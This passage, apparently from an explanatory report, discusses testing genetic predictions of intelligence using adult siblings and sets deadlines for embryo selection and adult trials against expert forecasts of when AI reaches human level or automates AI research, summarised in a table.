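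Researchers can test genetic predictions of intelligence without waiting for selected embryos to grow up. They can use adult siblings' DNA to predict which of them will score higher on an intelligence test, then compare the predicted differences with the real ones. If the predictions worked as well between siblings as between strangers, that would remove the worry that they reflect family circumstances. Showing that hundreds of changes in one embryo would be safe, and that their effects would keep adding up, would still require observing the children.

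Each method also has a deadline, which depends on when AI reaches human level or automates AI research. Burtsev cites a panel of 205 experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2050, with a quarter of the answers before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The table also includes Clark's date for automated AI research. The deadlines allow 20 to 25 years for a child to become a researcher, and an assumed 5 years for adults to complete the main trial and learn to use the new ability.

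| If AI can do the research by | Latest date to create the embryos | Latest date to start the main trial in adults |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2003 to 2008 | 2023 |
| 2039 | 2014 to 2019 | 2034 |
| 2050 | 2025 to 2030 | 2045 |
| 2065 | 2040 to 2045 | 2060 |

If AI can do the research by 2039, it is already too late for embryo methods to produce enhanced researchers before AI reaches that point, but a successful trial in adults could still matter if it began within about eight years.
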